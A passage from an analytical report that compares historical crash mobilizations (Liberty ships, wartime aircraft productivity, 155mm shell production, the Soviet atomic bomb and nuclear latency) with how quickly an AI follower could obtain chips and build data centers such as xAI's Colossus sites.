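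The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from laying the keel to delivery in December 1941. By 1943 the average was about six weeks. In November 1942 one Richmond yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, but this was a publicity feat for which workers had assembled huge sections beforehand.

Prefabrication also accounts for much of the ordinary improvement. Crews built sections away from the slipway and lifted them into place, so each ship occupied the slip for less time. Welding replaced most riveting, and a yard could train a welder for one repetitive task in weeks. The worst shortage was of precision gears for modern steam turbines. The Navy wanted those gears for warships, so the designers gave Liberty ships an old-fashioned piston steam engine that many more firms could make. The ships were slow, at about 11 knots, and some early welded hulls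 cracked.

Economists long treated the falling building times for Liberty ships as evidence of learning by doing, in which workers become more productive with experience. Peter Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that earlier studies had wrongly assumed the yards' equipment stayed constant. The yards kept adding cranes and workshops, and the measured effect of experience shrank considerably once he accounted for them. A government that relied on experience alone would therefore have cut its building times by less than it expected.

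### The dispute over wartime learning

The best recent evidence that pressure made factories more productive comes from aircraft production. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) uses archival records from individual production lines. Ilzetzki observes that earlier studies mostly showed a correlation: plants that had built more were also more productive. This could simply mean that efficient plants won more orders. To address this problem, he uses shifts in demand between aircraft with different strategic roles. For example, a change in the need for bombers relative to fighters gives some plants more work for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. He also measures output in physical units, so wartime prices don't affect the comparison.

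More demand raised productivity, chiefly in plants already short of capacity, which improved their production methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity mainly used more of it. In an early version of the study, which Ilzetzki presented in 2021, a 1 percent rise in demand raised productivity by 0.2 percent. If that rate held for large changes, doubling a plant's orders would make it about 15 percent more productive. In *Discussion*, a comment on the study, Chodorow-Reich (2021) warns that such effects are hard to isolate because the variables all affect one another and very tight labor markets are rare.

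The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023) that the mobilization made American manufacturing as a whole less productive. He finds that total factor productivity, or output relative to labor and capital combined, fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, cumulative drops of about a tenth and nearly a fifth. The period ending in 1944 is the fairer test because 1945 includes the winding down of war production. In 1948 productivity was still about 9 percent below its 1941 level.

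Total output rose a great deal over the same years, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2023) stresses in its summary of the article. The country made more weapons by using far more people and machines, but each produced less. Field's *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* attributes this lower productivity to abrupt changes in what factories made and to shortages of natural rubber and, on the East Coast, of petroleum. Field adds, in a reply to a symposium on the book, that most wartime learning was specific to products the country soon stopped making. The economic historian Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, calls the case persuasive, and surprising to anyone raised on stories of production miracles.

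Both findings can be true, because Ilzetzki compares aircraft lines with one another once they are running, while Field's totals also include the months when a car factory has torn out its old machinery and makes nothing, and the first months on an unfamiliar product. Field's result is less certain in one respect, since a total for all manufacturing has to weigh bombers against cars using prices from a government-controlled economy. The losses he describes matter to a country in a hurry mainly because they come early. A state that mobilizes gives up civilian output at once, but the gains Ilzetzki finds arrive only after production has started.

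### American shells since 2022

The 155-millimeter shell is the standard heavy artillery round of NATO armies. A metalworking plant forges and machines its steel body, and another plant fills it with explosive and packs it. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States was making about 14,000 shells a month. The Army set out to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025.

The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) puts production at 36,000 shells a month in March 2026, and Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu* reports that an Army representative confirmed that figure in July. The Army had earlier delayed its goal of 100,000 a month to mid-2026 and said it was producing 40,000, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000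 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*. Either output had fallen since then or the earlier figure was too high. The Army spent $4.5 billion on shell production from February 2022 to September 2025 (Vandiver 2026).

Steel bodies are the main limit on US production of 155mm shells, according to the inspector general's findings reported in Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). The table uses plant figures from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

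| Plant | Planned bodies a month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

Most of the criticism has fallen on Mesquite, which accounts for 30,000 of the monthly shortfall of roughly 55,000 shell bodies. But Scranton is 20,000 a month behind because of problems upgrading its equipment. Together, the four plants make 10,000 more bodies a month than the Army finishes shells, so bodies are probably not the only constraint. The Army also missed its goal for filling and packing shells, though it expects to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027, with a modernized plant in Iowa and new ones in Kansas and Arkansas.

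The Mesquite plant went wrong because of a decision meant to save time. The Army contracted General Dynamics in November 2022, and the company proposed adapting existing machinery for the M107, a 1958 shell, to make bodies for the longer and heavier M795. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quotes the inspector general's explanation that officials expected this to be faster than obtaining new machinery. They knew that nobody had proved the process. The company was missing milestones within seven months, yet the plant opened with a ceremony in May 2024. The Army ordered work to stop in August 2025. By March 2026 the Army had spent $469 million, and the plant had not made a single body that met the specifications.

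General Dynamics has since agreed to invest its own money. Bloomberg's sources, whom Altman cites, say it will invest $200 million and replace the machinery. The Army now plans on 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028.

Training, foreign sales and gifts to Ukraine have taken more than 3.6 million shells out of American stocks. Replacing them would take more than eight years at 36,000 shells a month, or three years at 100,000 a month, even if the Army fired and sold none in the meantime.

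### Shells in the European Union

In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year. By November its members had delivered about 300,000, all from existing stocks, and ANSA (2023) reports that they were only then placing joint orders for new shells. Boris Pistorius, the German defense minister, acknowledged that those who had warned about production were right. Cyprus Mail (2023) quotes him as saying that the money had been available but the production also had to be there.

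The Union's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, expected deliveries to reach 524,000 shells by the deadline, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU chief diplomat admits Union will supply Ukraine with 500,000 shells* (2024). Deliveries passed 980,000 in November 2024, and Borrell then expected them to reach the million by the end of the year, about nine months late (Cyprus Mail, 2024).

Production is harder to follow, because officials switch between citing output and capacity. In early 2024 Borrell said that capacity had risen by 40 percent since the invasion, to almost a million a year, which implies a starting point of about 700,000. *EU supplied to Kiev about 1.6 mln munitions since early 2025* (2025), from the Russian state agency TASS, reports that in 2025 another commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, gave the starting rate as 300,000. The article dates that rate to 2022 in one sentence and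 2023 in the next. The two starting figures may differ because Borrell's is for capacity and Dombrovskis's is for output.

The European Union spent €500 million on 31 projects, mostly for powder, explosives and shell bodies, aiming to make two million shells a year by the end of 2025. In February 2026 the defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said that Europe was making more than two million, as LB.ua's *Комісар ЄС з оборони* (2026) reports. If he is right, output has grown between threefold and sevenfold in four years, faster than in the United States. But no auditor has published a count of European plants like the American one.

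Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), which tracks the industry plant by plant, finds that deliveries are far below announced capacity. Rheinmetall, the largest producer, aimed to make 1.5 million shells a year by 2027 but has now moved that date to 2030. It opened a new plant at Unterlüß in Germany in August 2025, and the plant's first shipment to Ukraine, in the low tens of thousands of shells, left in July 2026.

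The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service estimates that Russia made about 3.4 million howitzer rounds in 2025. The American rate and Kubilius's figure add up to about 2.4 million a year, from two economies that together are many times larger than Russia's.

### What set the pace

The table measures several of these efforts from the first commitment to the first usable product and then to the intended rate.

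| Effort | Start | First usable output | Intended rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American DH-4 aircraft | April 1917 | August 1918 (16 months) | Not before the Armistice |
| Richmond shipyard | December 1940 | October 1941 (10 months) | 1943 (over 2 years) |
| Willow Run | April 1941 | Autumn 1942 (about 18 months) | 1944 (about 3 years) |
| Mesquite | November 2022 | None by March 2026 (40 months) | Not reached |

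Richmond was the quickest because its managers chose a product they could make with available equipment. The equipment available to Mesquite was for a different product. A follower that has the leader's model weights has an advantage over both because its product already works, but getting sites and equipment can still delay it by years.

Machine tools, such as the lathes and presses that shape metal parts, were the scarcest equipment in both world wars. American output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942. British and French orders had started that expansion too, giving toolmakers two years to grow before the United States entered the war. The adapted machinery at Mesquite and the old equipment at Scranton are examples of the same problem.

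American factories had the least trouble with explosives in 1918, after three years of Allied orders. DuPont began building the Old Hickory powder plant in Tennessee that March and was making powder there by July. In Europe today, the capacity to make explosives and propellant is growing more slowly than the capacity to forge shells. Poland's Nitro-Chem, which makes about 10,000 tonnes of TNT a year, is one of the few large TNT plants in NATO and also supplies the American military. Großwald reports that waits of 12 to 24 months for propellants and explosives have become normal.

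Skilled labor mattered most where the work was hard to simplify, as with the French recoil cylinders. Shipyards could divide their work into tasks that novices learned quickly. Willow Run did the same with aircraft but still struggled to keep the workers it trained. Accounts of the American shell program discuss machinery and the contractor's performance much more than a lack of workers.

Early orders eased all three shortages because they gave suppliers time to expand before the need became urgent. Britain and France placed orders in the United States up to three years before Pearl Harbor. The European Union promised a million shells before it had arranged to buy them, then spent much of the year doing so. American ammunition plants are still recovering from decades of low demand. UA.NEWS's *The U.S. will invest more than $4 billion* describes a new construction contract, running until November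 2031, for the Army's own plants, many of which have been in use since the Second World War.

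## The Soviet atomic bomb and states that could build one

In the summer of 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but very little uranium and no reactor or plutonium plant. It tested a copy of the bomb four years later, after spending most of that time obtaining uranium and making plutonium. The Soviet position in 1945 is the closest historical precedent for a developer that has a rival's model weights but lacks the chips to use them at scale.

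### What the spies delivered

Moscow got its first good information from London in autumn 1941, when a Soviet agent passed on a British report. The report concluded that a bomb would need only about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium (uranium with far more of the fissile isotope than occurs in nature) and could be ready in two or three years. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it a few months later.

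The most valuable informant was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. He reported that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which would set off a simple bomb too early and waste most of its force. Soviet physicists could not have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to measure. Fuchs also described the American solution, implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), he supplied a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions.

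Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, decided to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. Secrecy limited how widely they could use the intelligence. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars, which they attributed to remarkable intuition, and let them work out the details.

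### Uranium first, then plutonium

Reactors make plutonium by irradiating uranium, and a chemical plant then has to separate the plutonium out. The stolen design was useless without many tons of uranium. Medvedev (2015), in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, reports that Kurchatov asked for 200 tonnes of pure metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a production reactor. He had started with 700 grams of powder. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, records that Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide by May 1945.

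The rest came from defeated Germany. A Soviet team found nearly 100 tons of uranium oxide at a bombed factory in Oranienburg. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, learned that a company had hidden more in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns with that name, and they searched nine before finding over 100 tons in barrels at a leather tannery in the last. The Soviet teams brought home about 300 tons of uranium compounds in total. Oleynikov calculates that this was enough to start both reactors, which needed 46 and 150 tons. Kurchatov thought the find had saved a year.

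Stalin turned the project into a crash program on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He still had no secure long-term source of uranium, and Soviet prospectors didn't find large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany until 1946. The project employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000, according to Atomic Heritage Foundation figures from Holloway. About half of them mined or looked for uranium, and another 200,000 worked in construction. The weapons laboratory, enrichment plants and plutonium works together accounted for only about 100,000.

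The experimental reactor started in Moscow in December 1946, 16 months after Stalin's order. Building the production reactor in the Urals took until June 1948, and the test followed on August 29, 1949. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| First full-scale plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 |
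| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Time from first reactor to test | 31 months | 32 months |

The Soviet Union took as long as the United States to get from a first reactor to a bomb, even though it had the design from the start. The Americans had designed their bomb while they built the plants, so having a finished design saved the Soviets little time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Soviet engineers, whose country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. Without stolen and published information about reactors, they might well have taken longer.

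The Soviets spent the last 14 months before the test getting plutonium out of a troublesome plant. At its initial power of 100 megawatts, the reactor could make roughly 100 grams of plutonium a day, and a bomb of the American type needed about six kilograms, so two months of uninterrupted running would have been enough. According to histories of the plant, the main shutdown lasted about two months in early 1949. Holloway recalls in the interview that problems closed the reactor for a year, but such a long stoppage hardly fits between June 1948 and the test.

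The other route to a bomb, highly enriched uranium, provides the clearest evidence that the plant mattered more than the design. With enough of this material, the Soviet Union could have built a much simpler weapon that fires one piece of uranium into another. Holloway says this would have been the first Soviet bomb if the material had been available. But the enrichment plant ran into trouble and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

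### What the stolen design saved

According to Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's research, the best estimates are that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. The intelligence therefore saved roughly two or three years. Holloway stresses that Soviet physicists were already good enough to make use of it. In 1941 Khariton and a colleague had calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium, much the same as the British figure. The estimate is plausible because Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951, although by then they had a working plutonium plant and the experience of building the first bomb. They had also known since Hiroshima, without needing espionage, that a bomb would work.

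American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to need much longer. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, finds that five days before the test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Its analysts had come much closer in June 1947, when they calculated that the earliest possible date was January 1950. They assumed that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage of a small experimental reactor and would then proceed at the American pace. The reactor had started in December 1946, and counting from then would have given the summer of 1949.

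The analysts gave later dates mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich ores they knew of, and the Soviet Union had to use ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium. But there was good evidence that it was getting enough uranium anyway. In early 1947 an informant reported that a German chemical works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to make uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons a month. The CIA gave more weight to prewar geological surveys than to this evidence.

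The American monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and Stalin knew from Fuchs that there were few. He took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that the bomb did not intimidate him. The United States was four years ahead, but for much of that time most of its atomic power was latent too. The Soviet Union was still far behind after its first test. Holloway estimates that its stockpile was about a tenth the size of the American one for most of the 1950s.

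### How long a latent state would need

Political scientists say a state has nuclear latency if it has no bomb but could build one fairly soon. They usually count a state as latent once it has a plant that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the materials that delayed the Soviet project longest. Estimates of how long a latent state would need differ greatly, partly because they refer to different milestones. "Breakout time" is the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning this material into a weapon takes longer, and fitting the weapon to a missile takes longer still.

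The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later expanded enrichment. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that breakout would take about 12 days. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said a month later that Iran would need several more months to make an actual weapon. Days after Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, American press reports cited intelligence assessments that Iran had been up to three years away from being able to produce and deliver a nuclear weapon.

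Japan has a large civilian nuclear industry and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. An internal government study, which the newspaper *Sankei* reported in 2006, estimated that Japan would need three to five years to build a prototype warhead, although commentators often say it could build a bomb in six months. Japan has plenty of material, but its engineers have never designed a weapon, almost the reverse of the Soviet Union's position in 1945.

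### Whether latency deters

Michael Mazarr proposed in *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1995) that the nuclear powers dismantle their weapons and store the parts separately. A state that was attacked could still retaliate by reassembling its bombs, but only if enough parts survived the first attack. Thomas Schelling, a deterrence theorist, raised another problem in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009). States that had given up their bombs would keep plans to rebuild them at short notice, and in a crisis each would fear that a rival might finish first and threaten or attack it while it was still rebuilding.

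The states Mazarr describes would need days or weeks to recover a force they had already built. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* makes the bolder claim that states that have never had nuclear weapons, such as Brazil, Germany and Japan, can deter adversaries through their ability to build them. An adversary may hold back because it fears provoking the state into building a bomb, because the state could build one during a long conflict and then retaliate, or because it suspects the state already has one. The threat of delayed retaliation is the most relevant to AI followers, and it is weakest against an opponent who expects to win quickly, as Japan did in 1941.

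The effects of latency are hard to measure because threatened states have more reason to build enrichment plants. If latent states had more wars than others, the cause could be the danger that led them to seek latency. Fuhrmann's chapter *Reaping Rewards* (2024) addresses this by examining how the onset of latency affects fatal military disputes, international crises, other countries' foreign policy preferences and deployments of American troops. He finds that latency improves deterrence and brings influence, but can also set off conflict and arms races. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave, adds that states with restrained programs tend to benefit, while states actively pursuing a bomb face stronger opposition and may suffer preventive strikes.

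Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark were more pessimistic in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), finding in a statistical analysis that latency invited coercion without producing deterrence. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since an average over all latent states combines countries like Japan with countries like Iran. The difference between those countries matters more to a follower than the average does, because a state that stays latent may be fairly safe but becomes a more tempting target once others believe it has begun to mobilize.

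### Attacks on Iraq and Iran

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that Iraq lost years of work but its government became more determined to get a bomb. Before the attack, Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb but did not have a dedicated weapons program. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started one in secret. It relied on enriching uranium, which was slower and harder than using a reactor, and it was badly run, but Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 interrupted the program.

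Iran had far more to lose in June 2025, when Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days. It had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent that weapons need. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said this was enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Iran's latency did not deter either country, and both gave its nuclear program as a reason to strike. They attacked again on February 28, 2026, when most experts thought Iran was still years from a weapon.

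A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was probably closer to two years. Grossi told the United Nations Security Council in October 2026, 16 months after the first strikes, that his agency had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). The estimate of a few months therefore looks too short for the known plants, though the second war may have prolonged the delay.

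The fate of the enriched uranium is much less certain. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify where it was or rule out that Iran had diverted it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Before the war, inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan. Iran has declared an enrichment plant there that inspectors have never seen, because the bombing began on June 13, 2025, the day they had planned to visit. Iran could make weapons-grade material fairly quickly if it has kept both the uranium and some working centrifuges, but it may need years if it has lost either. The strikes probably lengthened Iran's mobilization time, but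 also made it much harder for outsiders to estimate.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Chips and data centers correspond to uranium and reactors, since a thief cannot get any of them by copying a file. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and the Soviet Union had no usable bomb until it had made that much. A thief who already has a few hundred suitable chips can start using a stolen AI model almost at once, then run more copies as more chips arrive.

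The stolen 1945 American bomb design also still produced a devastating weapon in 1949. A copied AI model, however, soon becomes outdated, so a follower that needs years to build its fleet will have to obtain or train several new models in the meantime.

AI chips also have ordinary uses, while uranium enriched to 60 percent has very few. Iran's stockpile was alarming in itself, but a company or state can buy a great many chips to serve customers without showing any intention of challenging the leader, and redirect the chips later. It can therefore build up latent power more safely than a state enriching uranium can. This ambiguity about intentions would also complicate the sabotage threats that some strategists propose to deter dangerous AI projects.

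A large data center is nevertheless easier to find than a few hundred kilograms of uranium in a tunnel, because it needs a big building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. But if an attacker destroyed it, copies of the model's weights could survive elsewhere, and the owner could run the model again on any chips it could buy or rent.

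## How xAI built its Colossus data centers

xAI has built AI data centers faster than anyone else so far. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and it now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. In early 2024 it had no large cluster of its own and rented chips from Oracle. By that September it was running one of the world's largest clusters, in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Less than two years later it had a second Memphis site with about eleven times the computing power of that first cluster.

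### How long a data center usually takes

A developer first needs land, permits and a source of electricity. Contractors then put up the building, known as the shell, and install transformers, backup power and cooling. The chips normally arrive near the end, because they and the equipment around them account for 70 to 80 percent of the cost and bring in no revenue while idle. Technicians mount the chips in racks, connect the racks with a fast network and test everything under load, a step called commissioning.

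Several of these steps can overlap. Specialized firms often obtain permits for several sites at once and sell the ready ones to technology companies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) examined 20 American projects, some still under construction, and found that electricity is usually the slowest part. Projects that relied mainly on their own generators took an average of 13 months from announcement or groundbreaking to the first running chips, compared with 25 months for those that relied on the grid.

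Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought those averages were too optimistic for new projects because queues for grid connections had grown and the sample, from Epoch AI's database, probably favored large and fast projects. They estimated 18 months to first operation with on-site power and 30 with grid power, plus about a year to bring a 100-megawatt site to full capacity. The average of the two routes was 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They have less confidence in the foreign figures, and none of the estimates includes the early search for land and permits. For the very large sites that Epoch AI tracks, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

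### Colossus 1

Musk received quotes of 18 to 24 months for a new data center, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. He instead took over a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. On September 2, 2024, he announced that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips had come online there, and that the whole job had taken 122 days.

Counting back 122 days gives a start on May 3. The project became public in June, which Fortune (2024) reported as the month xAI chose the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first construction work, a new road on the site, to April 24, which would make the total 131 days. Either way, xAI took a little over four months.

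The finishing date is harder to check. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 25,000 H100-equivalents on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, but September 2 is just the day of Musk's announcement. The complete cluster needed about 139 megawatts, and Musk did not say how many of the chips could run at full power at once.

Networking and commissioning seem to have gone very quickly. Nvidia, which supplied the chips and the network, said training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. But Nvidia had an interest in advertising that speed, and a cluster can start training well before engineers have every chip working reliably.

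xAI also says it doubled the cluster to around 200,000 chips in another 92 days, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports. Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 17, 2025, which is 168 days after Musk's first announcement. Both figures could be right if xAI started its count in mid-November, when it may have begun installing the second batch. For someone estimating mobilization time, 168 days is the more useful number, because it includes the wait between batches. Another 30,000 chips of a newer type brought the site to about 276,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025.

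### Electricity before the grid was ready

The old factory came with about 15 megawatts of power, roughly a tenth of what the first 100,000 chips needed. xAI made up much of the difference with mobile gas turbines and used large Tesla batteries to smooth out sudden swings in demand. Work continued on the substations that would connect the site to the grid. Satellite images show a second substation almost connected in March 2025 and a third with its cables attached in February 2026, nearly 22 months after construction began.

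The full grid connection therefore took about as long as it does elsewhere, and xAI saved time by running chips before it was finished. In 2026 Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, put the site's grid supply at 300 megawatts and counted 12 remaining turbines with about 198 megawatts of combined capacity. It also counted 119 batteries that could deliver roughly 120 megawatts for short periods.

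xAI ran turbines in Memphis before it had air permits for them. County officials treated them as temporary equipment that did not need permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, disagreed and counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs in the spring of 2025. Its main concern was smog-forming pollution close to residential neighborhoods. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, and the group appealed. By then the chips had been running for most of a year.

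Permits can come quickly where officials favor the project. The operator of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, applied to run ten gas turbines on January 11, 2025, and the state approved them 11 days later. The site had its first 147 megawatts running 13 months after work began, which is quick but about three times as long as Colossus 1 took.

xAI later had to replace some of the temporary equipment in Memphis. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capacity fell by about a quarter in September 2025, while xAI was removing air-cooled chillers and installing cooling towers, and recovered by November. Epoch AI bases this estimate on the visible cooling equipment, so xAI may not have had to switch off that many chips.

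### Colossus 2

xAI began clearing land for its second site in February 2025, again next to an existing building. The table gives the stages from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
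| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

The first stage took less than eight months, even though it was larger than Colossus 1 was after ten months. xAI put the gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. According to Cleanview, the site still had no utility power in May 2026.

Outside observers also overestimated xAI's speed. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said xAI took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for similar projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. At six months the site had enough chillers for 200 megawatts, but the turbines in Mississippi were not yet fully connected. Bisnow added that the site could reach a gigawatt three months later. It was still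 at 239 megawatts in January 2026 and did not get close to a gigawatt until June.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the site would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The site had reached about 80 percent of that by June, and Epoch now expects the next large addition in early 2027. Despite these delays, xAI built more than a million H100-equivalents of capacity in under 16 months, less time than the average American grid-connected project needed to switch on its first chips.

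Epoch AI's estimate of 946 megawatts for Colossus 2, which it still used in September 2026, is partly independent of the company. Epoch started from the number of chips that SpaceX disclosed to investors, then checked the estimate against the cooling equipment in satellite images, which could support about 850 megawatts, and the turbines, which could support about 900. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts.

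SpaceX claims in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its public share sale, to be the first to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The scale is plausible, since cooling adds a good deal to the 946 megawatts. "Coherent" means that all the chips can work together as one machine, which satellite images cannot confirm. In practice, SpaceXAI now shares the site with Anthropic and the coding firm Cursor.

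By November 2026, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken Colossus 2 in power, with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because its newer Nvidia chips do more computing per watt than Amazon's chips.

### What another follower could copy

Housing the chips is the easiest step to copy. Many industrial regions have empty factories, and a developer without one can use something cheaper than a conventional data center. Meta's first five buildings in New Albany, Ohio, took two to three years. It then decided to put chips in five large tents, which it expected to finish within a year, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*.

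On-site power is harder to copy in 2026 than it was in 2024, because many developers now want it. The makers of large gas turbines have filled their order books for years ahead, and demand has spread to smaller turbines like those in Memphis. Higher prices will deter few buyers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data center $543 million over its life, while a doubling of turbine prices costs only $168 million. Fuel cells are available in three to four months but are considerably more expensive.

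The alternative is to wait for the grid. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes up to five, up from about a year before the pandemic. In 2024, American power plant projects of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect, then took another 35 months to start operating. A follower could avoid some of this delay by buying a site that already has a connection, but others could do the same.

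The chips are the hardest part. Musk had enough money to order 100,000 of them and enough standing with Nvidia to get them quickly. He also redirected some that Nvidia had set aside for his car company, Tesla, saying that Tesla had nowhere to plug them in. A follower without a sister company that had chips to spare would have had to wait for new ones.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limit how fast chipmakers can increase supply. Each AI processor needs stacks of this memory beside it to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Outside China, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory in quantity, and before the end of 2025 both SK Hynix and Micron said they had sold their entire 2026 output. Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of this work, both for Nvidia and many of its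 competitors.

Buyers who spend more can get chips ahead of others, but they cannot quickly increase the total supply. TSMC started building its first chip plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. SpaceX lists chip manufacturing among the main constraints on AI and plans a chip venture called Terafab with Tesla and Intel, but so far it has agreed only to a general framework with Tesla, with no timetable. A data center can now be built much faster than a chip factory, so followers that have not reserved chips could easily end up with an empty building. Chinese developers also face American export controls.

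Few followers could afford to copy xAI. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion and that of Colossus 2, as of June 2026, at $35.8 billion. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, while its operating loss grew to $6.4 billion from $1.56 billion in 2024, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. The AI business also spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. SpaceX's profitable satellite internet service earned $4.4 billion in 2025, less than the AI business's operating loss alone.

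| Step | Usual obstacle | What xAI did | Could another follower do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
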